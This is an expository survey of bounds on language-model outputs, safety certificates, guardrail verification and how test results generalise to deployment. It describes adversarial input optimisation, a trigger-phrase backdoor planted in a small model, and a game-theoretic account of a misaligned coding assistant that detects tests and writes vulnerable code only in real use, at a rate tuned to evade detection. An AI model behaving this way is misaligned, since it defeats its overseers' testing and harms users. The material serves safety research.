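Programs often divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.2 stretches the range [−10, 10] to [−50, 50] and lowers the guaranteed minimum probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The common 32-bit format rounds such a number to zero, so the program may give zero probability to a token whose exact probability is positive.

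Truncated sampling deliberately excludes tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 20, at most 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰¹, full-length strings remain possible for a given prompt. With greedy decoding (k = 1), only one string remains. But the remaining strings depend on the weights and the prompt, and they may include harmful ones. For instance, a request to repeat a harmful sentence can make each of its tokens the most probable in turn.

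### The shape of the set of logits

Many transformers guarantee a finite R because they normalise the final vector before computing the logits. *Layer normalisation*, or LN, takes a vector of d numbers, subtracts their average from each and rescales the result to length √d. It then multiplies each entry by a trained number from a list γ and adds one from a list β. As Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, note, the length of the result is at most √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖. The logit of token i is the dot product of this vector with a list of weights wᵢ for that token, so

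|zᵢ| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖(√d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖).

If a model's final layer normalisation acts on vectors of dimension d = 4,096, with every entry of the gain γ equal to 1 and every entry of the bias β equal to 0, the normalised vector has length at most 64. If the output weight vector wᵢ for each token i has length 0.5, every logit then lies in [−32, 32]. This bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for every prompt. In a model without a final normalisation, a designer can still keep every logit between −R and R by replacing each logit z with R·tanh(z/R).

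The set of possible logits is much smaller than the box [−R, R]ⱽ. Before scaling by γ, the normalised vectors form a sphere within the flat space of vectors whose entries average zero. Multiplying by γ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, adding β shifts it, and the token weights map it to another ellipsoid in the space of logits. With d = 4,096, the 100,000 logits can therefore vary in at most 4,095 independent directions. To avoid dividing by zero, real programs add a small constant when they rescale, so the logits lie slightly inside the ellipsoid's surface.

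This geometry can exclude some strings under greedy decoding. If a token's weights are exactly halfway between those of two other tokens, its logit is always the average of their logits. Its logit can therefore never be higher than both of theirs, and greedy decoding can produce the token only in a tie. But there is no reason to expect the excluded strings to be the harmful ones.

### A bounded part and an unbounded whole

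Inside a transformer, normalisation has nearly the opposite effect. A typical block computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where f is an attention layer or a small network and x is carried forward unchanged. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if f is continuous, g is *surjective*, meaning that every vector y in ℝᵈ is the output for some input. The proof has four steps:

1. LN(x) always lies in a ball of fixed radius. The ball is compact and f is continuous, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
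2. Choose any target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M.
3. F therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point x* where it is.
4. So x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y.

The function x + 5 sin x shows why this works for single numbers. The second term always lies between −5 and 5, so the sum exceeds any limit when x is large enough. For example, the sum equals 100 for some x between 95 and 105. An unbounded term such as −x could cancel the input completely.

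This is consistent with the theorem that a continuous network on a compact domain has a compact output range, because x can be any vector in ℝᵈ, which is not compact. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of such blocks is too. If the model then applies a final normalisation, the normalisation can receive any vector, and the logits reach every point of their ellipsoid.

Other components cannot produce every output. Jiang and Haghtalab show that ordinary attention without the carried-forward x is not surjective for a set of weights too large to dismiss as exceptional. For example, suppose two positions hold the numbers a₁ and a₂. The first output is a₁, and the second is an average of a₁ and a₂ with weights proportional to exp(−a₁a₂) and exp(−a₂²). When a₁ is 0, the second output is a₂/(exp(a₂²) + 1), which never exceeds about 0.28 because a larger a₂ gets a much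 smaller weight. No input can therefore produce 0 as the first output and 1 as the second.

Applying layer normalisation after the residual addition, as in LN(x + f(x)), confines the output to an ellipsoid. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for almost every choice of weights, one simple type of network can still produce every output in that ellipsoid.

### Typed prompts

The surjectivity theorem assumes that someone can feed the model any vectors. A user who types a prompt can only choose tokens, and each token has a fixed vector. The 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens produce at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different final vectors, and no finite set of points fills ℝᵈ. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that their theorems don't directly cover attacks through typed prompts.

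Some pairs of output vectors are provably unreachable when a model generates in two steps, using its first output vector as its next input. Each block can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first.

Inputs that make a language model produce a given text can be easy to find when the inputs can be chosen freely. Jiang and Haghtalab took 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. They adjusted the input vectors one position at a time by gradient descent until GPT-2's outputs matched the target. This worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token. A model's ability to produce a sentence is therefore weak evidence that it memorised that sentence, at least when someone has chosen unusual inputs.

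The attacker in such an experiment must already know the target text, which limits the danger for language. The danger may be greater for robots, where an attacker could know exactly which movement would cause a collision. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the theorem to a common type of robot controller and suggest that a video played to the robot could induce almost any sequence of actions. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it requires unbounded input values and a camera's pixel values lie in a fixed range.

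*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer is almost certainly *injective* on typed prompts, meaning that different prompts always give different final vectors. The proof assumes random starting weights, a finite number of ordinary training steps and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a smooth function of the weights that must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1, and training doesn't move them into it.

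In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that produced the same final vector. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from one layer's internal vectors at every position. In exact arithmetic, then, each final vector comes from at most one typed prompt, although if the input vectors don't have to correspond to text, they can produce any final vector.

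Rounding changes the injectivity result too. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its final vector, which at 16 bits each allow at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ different vectors. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and limit of 1,024 tokens allow about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts, so some prompts must share a vector, though tests would almost never find such a pair by chance. Even an injective model can answer questions wrongly, because injectivity only means that different prompts produce different vectors.

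### Bounds on the probability of harmful text

Since plain sampling makes every string possible, some researchers bound the total probability of unacceptable ones. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for a single prompt and a rule that no continuation can repair once a text has broken it, such as "never reveal this email address". Their tool works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer. The probability that the finished answer obeys the rule lies between 0 and 1.
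2. Take the most probable unfinished text and run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token.
3. Discard every continuation that breaks the rule, and set aside any that ends the answer.
4. Add up the probabilities. The finished texts give a lower bound on obeying the rule, and the finished and unfinished texts together give an upper bound. Return to step 2 until the bounds are close or the budget runs out.

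Suppose the first token is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C breaks the rule. The answer then obeys the rule with probability at most 0.9. Next, the tool extends A and finds that the answer ends there, without breaking the rule, with probability 0.8 and breaks the rule with probability 0.1. This raises the lower bound to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and reduces the upper bound by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, to 0.83. The tool can save memory by not extending unlikely tokens, as long as it still counts their probability in the upper bound.

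Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models with limits of 16 to 48 tokens per answer and 100 runs of the model per prompt. They called a prompt risky if the tool proved that at least 10 per cent of answers would break the rule. The percentages of risky prompts for five of the models were:

| Model | Leaked email address | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
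| Phi-4 | 57 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59 | 41 | 61 | 65 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 66 | 10 | 82 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A low figure can mean that a model is safe or that the search ended too early. For Phi-4 on toxic text, the tool used 99 of its 100 runs on average, so it usually ran out of runs before the bounds were close together. Even so, it found much more than random sampling. On insecure code, it proved that an average of 25 per cent of prompts across six models were risky, while a method that sampled whole answers proved this for 9 per cent with ten times the budget.

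Each of these bounds covers only one prompt. To cover a wider set, Suresh and colleagues drew 50 random prefixes designed to make a model misbehave and added each to the same request for an email address. Using the tool, they proved 29 of the resulting prompts risky for Llama-3.2-3B. This gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 43 to 72 per cent for the share of risky prompts with prefixes from that distribution. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang applies similar statistics to whole conversations by drawing sequences of related questions at random. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response reached 70 per cent.

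Much rarer failures need a more targeted search. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) explores the same tree of possible answers but looks first where harm is likely. It averages the model's internal vectors for 64 harmful answers to the prompt and for 64 harmless ones, and calls the difference between the two averages a "harmful direction". The search favours unfinished answers that are both probable and close to this direction. Whenever a checker marks a text as harmful, the search adds that text's probability to a running total.

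The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm because the search counts only harmful texts it has found and counts each one once. If the harmful direction is useless, the bound is smaller but still sound. Nazeri and colleagues get the upper bound from ordinary random sampling, with 95 per cent confidence.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a temperature of 1, top-10 sampling and 1,000 generated tokens in total. The probability of a harmful answer was between 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the bounds were 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.264. The upper bounds are weak because 1,000 tokens allow few complete answers. With no harmful answers observed, upper bounds of 0.052 and 0.264 correspond to about 69 and 12 samples.

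The lower bounds are still far tighter than the one that follows from bounded logits, which for R = 10 guarantees a particular five-token answer a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁸. Truncation does not solve the problem. In one experiment, the search found an odd token that was improbable but always among the top ten, and after that token the model gave harmful answers.

A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe, but a developer needs a low upper bound to show that it is safe enough. The result also depends on the checker, which in three of the four experiments looked for any of three words. Such a checker would flag a warning that mentions one of the words and miss a harmful answer that uses a synonym.

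### Certificates for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain an upper bound that holds for every prompt, including prompts from an attacker. Their method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. It combines a general model L with a small *guide model* G, which has learned only from texts on the permitted subject. For a prompt x, VALID does the following:

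1. Draw an answer y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where L(y | x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to y, and k is a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise try again, up to T times in all, and then decline to answer.

In a single try, the system returns y with probability at most L(y | x), and it returns y only if this is no more than 2ᵏᴺG(y). Over T tries, therefore,

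P(system returns y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, which the guide never receives, so an attacker can't change the bound by rewording the prompt. For a 20-token answer with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, if the text is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. If the text is on-topic and each token gets 2⁻³, the bound is 2⁴⁰, which is greater than 1 and therefore restricts nothing, as intended.

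For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. When they set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good answers, 95 per cent of the off-topic test answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. The same was true of two other systems, one for Shakespeare and one for computing news. Lowering the bounds reduces accuracy. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4 per cent. The score fell to 66.7 per cent when every off-topic test answer had to have a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7 per cent when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

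Each bound applies to one exact string, while a forbidden message can take many forms. If a text has 20 places where any of four wordings would do, it has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², versions. Even if each version's probability were capped at 10⁻¹⁰, the system could still produce one of them every time. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list all forbidden strings, so they check a finite sample.

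In principle, one can add up the bounds. For answers of N tokens, the total probability of forbidden text is at most T · 2ᵏᴺ times the probability that the guide would produce forbidden text of that length. With N = 20, k = 5 and T = 1, the factor is about 10³⁰. The total bound is then below 1 only if the guide produces forbidden text less than once in 10³⁰ answers, and no feasible number of random tests could establish that.

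The guide also does not use the prompt, so it can accept a response that doesn't suit the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about filing tax reports but a bad one to a question about how often to shower. A tax chatbot's guide would accept it in both cases.

PRISM, the successor to VALID, improves the guide. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) train an existing billion-parameter model on 20,000 medical and 20,000 other answers. They train one version to give medical answers a high probability and other answers a low one, and another, PRISM-BC, to classify answers as medical or not. On PubMedQA, PRISM-BC's accuracy was 72.4 per cent at both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 72.5 per cent for the unrestricted model.

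In the same comparison, VALID scored 31.8 and 0.4 per cent, far below the 66.7 and 47.7 per cent that Emde and colleagues reported. The certificate depends on the most permissive bound in the sample of forbidden texts, so a different sample could produce such a gap. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about any single figure.

PRISM-BC's proof for a single string works for any positive score G(y), including a classifier's. But such scores need not add up to 1 over all strings, as probabilities do, so they give no useful limit on the total probability of forbidden text.

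It is also much easier to certify that a model stays on topic than that its answers are correct. Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing false explanations for them. PRISM-BC separated these from genuine answers with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.99 for unrelated conversations. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The original VALID guide scored 0.64 on the false explanations, below the 0.72 of an ordinary small model with no special training.

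### Verifying the filter

Jiang and Haghtalab treat surjectivity as further evidence that safety training isn't enough without a separate filter. One such filter, a *guardrail classifier*, reads a prompt or an answer and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The classifier's output range is easy to bound, but that bound doesn't show that every harmful text scores above the threshold, which is what a developer needs to know.

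Nobody has a mathematical description of "every harmful text", so in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use a region of the classifier's internal space instead. They run 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier, record the vector x that enters its last layer for each text, and enclose these vectors in a box. The last layer computes σ(w·x + b), so its lowest score over the box can be found by choosing, for each side separately, the end that gives the lower score. Interval propagation is exact here because there is only one layer and each coordinate appears once.

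Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. None passed verification, either with one box around all the texts or with several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. A box can fail because it contains vectors that no text produces. But some of the known toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.07, below thresholds that ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, so a single box around all the texts was certain to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed this problem without verification.

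The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in an earlier test. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with the classifier missing up to about 3 per cent of toxic texts in general.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the vectors and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scored above the threshold. At the standard thresholds, the share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. At a lower threshold, BERT's share rose to 100 per cent, even though some of the toxic texts used to fit the curve scored below that threshold. The figure applies to the fitted curve, which evidently misses some real failures, as RoMA's bell curve can miss a rare fault.

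Even if a box passed, that would certify only the last layer. The earlier layers compute each text's vector, and the vector for a newly worded threat could fall outside every box.

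## From tested behaviour to behaviour in deployment

Kezins and colleagues drew their boxes around toxic texts they already had, but a developer needs to know about texts that users haven't written yet. Every set of tests leaves a similar gap. Showing that the test results are compact doesn't close it, because any finite set is compact, whatever the network does on other inputs.

### The premises that do the work

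An argument from tests to use relies on four premises:

1. Inputs in deployment come from the domain the engineers tested.
2. Each kind of input is about as common in the tests as in deployment.
3. The model and its surroundings stay the same.
4. Whoever judges the tests recognises failures.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly accept a reliability claim only with a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that expires when the model, its data or its tools change. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The resulting action is wrong, although no component seems to have failed on its own.

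The second premise has a strict form in software testing. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of that case in real operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses photos of 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses photos of 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Using more photos in the same proportions would not bring either tester's result closer to that figure.

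The fourth premise affects the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate after 3,000 tests with no observed failures. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.002. If the judge never notices a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on the rate of that kind.

### Inputs that become more common

Engineers can often tolerate some difference between tests and use if they can limit its size. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose deployment makes no input more than k times as likely as testing did, so that Q(x) ≤ kP(x) for every x. If fail(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 otherwise, then

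Σ Q(x) fail(x) ≤ k Σ P(x) fail(x).

The left side is the failure rate in deployment and the sum on the right is the failure rate in testing, so the deployment rate is at most k times the testing rate. For k = 20, a failure rate of 0.001 in testing means a rate of at most 0.02 in deployment. The same argument works for the average of any nonnegative loss.

The worst case occurs when exactly the inputs that cause failures become k times as common. The fuel gauge in the earlier example misread a nearly empty tank on steep tilts, a combination that occurred in one reading out of 10,000 on ordinary roads. If a mountain route makes this combination 100 times as common, the gauge fails in one reading out of 100.

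The factor k also multiplies confidence limits, so with k = 20, the 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.02. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) develops confidence limits for systems whose test conditions differ from their operating conditions.

A group of users is a special case. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the tested population, which corresponds to k = 1/α. The highest average loss in any such group is the *conditional value-at-risk*, roughly the average over the worst share α of all cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a system that detects people on railway tracks misses people with light skin with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the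 groups are equally large, the average is about 10⁻⁸, which meets a requirement of 10⁻⁸. But the second group faces twice that risk, almost exactly the maximum the bound allows for α = ½.

An engineer can also start from an acceptable loss and look for the smallest group size at which every group is guaranteed to stay within it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates this size from data. If the overall failure rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.01, the k-fold bound guarantees the acceptable rate for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The paper's error bound becomes large for very small groups, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental, because only a small part of the data is then relevant.

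Another way to measure the change is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to a tool that flags AI-written text. If the probability of an alert is at most α for reference documents, then for documents from another distribution it is at most α plus the distance between the two distributions. This holds even if the distance is unknown, but a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance. When documents may follow any distribution, a small sample from deployment can't provide that limit.

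For the dogs and cats, the two methods give these limits on the failure rate in Germany:

| Test photos | Failure rate in tests | k | Limit from k | Limit from total variation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs, 900 cats | 6% | 4.3 | 26% | 39% | 9.3% |
| 900 dogs, 100 cats | 14% | 5.7 | 80% | 61% | 9.3% |

Both limits are valid but loose, because each summarises the change as a single number and does not use the classifier's failure rate on each animal.

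### Inputs nobody tested

No finite k covers an input that had no chance of appearing in the tests. Suppose that a share q of deployment inputs is of this kind, that the average loss on the other inputs is m, and that the loss never exceeds B. The average loss in deployment is then at most

(1 − q)m + qB.

When m = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the limit is 0.0098 + 0.02 = 0.0298 if B = 1 and 0.0098 + 2 = 2.0098 if B = 100.

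This is how a known loss range helps with untested inputs. For the gauge's absolute error, the sigmoid guarantees B = 1. If a proof over a wider domain showed that the error never exceeds 0.1, the limit would fall to 0.0118. But calculating the limit requires q. An engineer who knows only B can't rule out that every input in deployment is new, in which case the limit is B itself.

When B is large, better results on tested inputs barely lower the limit. With B = 100, reducing m from 0.01 to zero lowers it only from 2.0098 to 2. The formula also assumes that m still holds in deployment for the tested kinds of input. If some of these have become up to k times as common, km has to replace m.

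### Close variants of a question

An input can look very similar to the tested ones and still cause a failure. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each family. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. From the results they estimated how often one answer is right and how often 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all right:

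| Model | One answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop occurs because 16 answers give a model 16 chances to fail. If failures were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. It does better because its failures recur on the same few questions. Repeating a question that such a model has answered correctly therefore adds little information, and testing a new variant adds more.

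Success on three variants is weak evidence about the fourth. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 runs on that variant, and 11 in 324 runs on the other three combined. A tester who used only those three would have measured a failure rate of 3.4 per cent, but a customer who needed the fourth would have seen 72 per cent. Testing all four variants gives a rate of 20.6 per cent. For a customer who uses only one of them, k = 4, so the k-fold bound is 82 per cent, which is above the 72 per cent observed on the worst variant.

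These failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also used a language model to grade the answers. Another model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3 per cent of them as possibly correct. That review couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

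### Identical results, different behaviour

Two models can agree on every possible test from one distribution and still behave differently in use. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They start with a model f that ignores an input variable v, and add the term W·v to its score to make a second model f′. If v is zero for every input that can occur during certification, the two models give the same outputs, so they also score the same on accuracy, calibration and any other measure based on inputs, outputs and correct answers. In deployment, v is 1 for some inputs, and a large enough W changes the answers f′ gives for them.

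In a numerical check, f and f′ made identical predictions during certification, but in deployment f was right on 82 per cent of inputs and f′ on 41 per cent. The mixture bound still holds here. If both models fail on 18 per cent of inputs when v is zero, f′ can fail on 59 per cent of all inputs only if v is non-zero for at least half of them.

The construction resembles a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that a trigger in the input activates. Shakhovska and colleagues planted one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, by adding a rare phrase to part of its training data. On clean data, *coverage*, which is how often a set of predicted labels includes the correct one, stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, as in the unaltered model. But when they added the phrase to the inputs at deployment, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent without the backdoor.

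Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification against such failures requires evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. The theorem supports this conclusion for certificates that use only data from the certification distribution. It proves that a bad case exists but does not establish how common such cases are. A single test with v = 1 could expose the difference between the two models. A worst-case proof could also distinguish them if its domain included v = 1, because verification tools analyse the weights.

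Ordinary change over time can also cause problems. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier on messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages people would forward most. Coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 by May, and the share of confident but wrong answers rose from 2 to 9 per cent, although the classifier hadn't changed.

### One recipe, ten networks

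Engineers also change the model, for instance by retraining it. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All were about 99.5 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

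Le and Cao then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 images to prove that no small change to the image alters the network's answer. At one size of change, the networks passed on an average of 54.3 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

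A certificate therefore applies only to one set of weights. After retraining, an engineer has to run the verification again, even if accuracy has barely changed. The measured spread may partly reflect how easy each network is to verify, since the tool can run out of time before proving a true property.

Le and Cao warn against simply choosing the seed with the most certificates. For the digits, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. With only ten networks, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell whether the advantage lasts. Selection doesn't invalidate the proofs, because each one still holds for its image and network. But an engineer who wants to know how many new images the chosen network can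 handle needs a fresh sample.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a system responds to an input in the same way whether or not the input is a test. This assumption can fail, as it did when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by measuring it in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and fast in all others.

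Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to calculate how much passed tests are worth in such cases. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if no test reveals deliberately vulnerable code. Before testing, the company gives a probability of 50 per cent that the assistant is *misaligned*, which here means that it acts to get vulnerable code into use. The value of the tests depends on what a misaligned assistant can detect:

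| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Probability of misalignment after passing | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| can always tell tests from use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| can never tell them apart | 37% | 27% | 10 |

The first row shows the naive argument. A misaligned assistant has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing all the tests, so a pass reduces the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. In the second row, the misaligned assistant writes secure code in every test and vulnerable code in every use. Aligned and misaligned assistants both pass, so the company learns nothing about which one it has.

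The third row requires a short calculation. An assistant that can't distinguish the settings must use the same probability p of writing vulnerable code in both. If only vulnerabilities in use count as a gain, the best p maximises the chance of passing times the expected number of vulnerabilities:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The maximum is at p = 1/1,001, so the tests catch a misaligned assistant 63 per cent of the time and keep its rate of vulnerable code low when they miss it.

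Partial recognition can be nearly as bad as complete recognition. Suppose that 5 per cent of real uses contain an unmistakable sign that they aren't tests, such as a live customer database, and that no test contains one. A misaligned assistant can write secure code when the sign is absent and vulnerable code when it is present. It passes every test, however many the company runs, and still produces about 500 vulnerabilities in 10,000 real uses. The sign has the same role as the input v in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem.

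The tests are also weaker if the company's checks miss some vulnerabilities, because a misaligned assistant can then write those both in tests and in use. Kovařík and colleagues stress that all these models are simple illustrations, and warn against reading the numbers as predictions about real systems.

A sound output bound avoids this problem because it holds for every input in its domain, whether or not the input looks like a test. VALID's limit on the probability of a given text is one such bound. But to exclude vulnerable code with a bound like this, someone would first have to specify which programs are vulnerable.

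### Modelling the operating domain

For systems that don't react to being tested, engineers can make the second premise explicit. Wiesbrock divides the operating domain into classes and assigns each a probability. For an automatic train, the classes combine features such as the type of line, the curvature of the track, the state of the signals and the weather. Engineers specify how common each feature is on its own and how features depend on each other, for example that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the engineers draw test cases according to these probabilities.

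The model also determines when to stop testing. Suppose a system must fail on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs and the engineers expect a true failure rate of half that. If they accept a 5 per cent risk each of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the system, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests. Each test needs a correct answer for comparison, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

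Engineers can also re-weight old results. The first tester measured failure rates of 5 per cent for cats and 15 per cent for dogs. Weighting these by the proportions in Germany gives 9.3 per cent, the correct figure. This estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 representative photos, because the rate for dogs comes from only 100 photos. Re-weighting also requires tests in every class that occurs in deployment, so it would not have worked if the tester had photographed no dogs.

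Ideally, engineers would divide the domain until the failure rate is the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough statistical model is better than none. Kelly and colleagues' spatial questions show how fine the division might have to be, since any practical model would probably put all four variants in one class.

### Monitoring in use

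Engineers can check the probabilities in such a model once the system is running. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting how many real inputs fall into each class and updating the model with these counts. Pooling the counts from all installed copies of the system makes the updates faster.

Monitoring can also supply the missing q. The gauge's software only has to check whether voltage, tilt and temperature are within their limits. If none of 10,000 independent readings from ordinary use falls outside these limits, q is at most about 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence. With m = 0.01 and B = 100, the limit on the average loss is then about 0.04, compared with 2.01 for q = 0.02. This result applies to future use only if conditions don't change. Monitoring is also much harder for photographs or text, because no short list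 of limits defines what the engineers have tested.

Some monitors track errors instead of inputs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes one that repeatedly calculates a lower confidence limit on the average loss in deployment. It raises an alarm if this limit exceeds the upper confidence limit from the original tests by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level, however long the monitoring continues. But the method needs the loss on real inputs, so someone has to find out the correct answers for them.

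Correct answers are often unavailable or arrive too late. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a test for harmful changes that works without correct answers. With enough data from the original distribution, its false-alarm rate is close to a level the user chooses. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs. Errors fell by 28 per cent when they used it to decide whether a model should decline to answer. Someone else has to handle the cases the model declines.

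### Field data

With records from real use, engineers don't need to ask whether tests are representative, at least for the conditions in which they collected the records. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 *disengagements*, cases in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They divide the number of disengagements by the miles driven, because a raw count would make a company look worse just for driving more.

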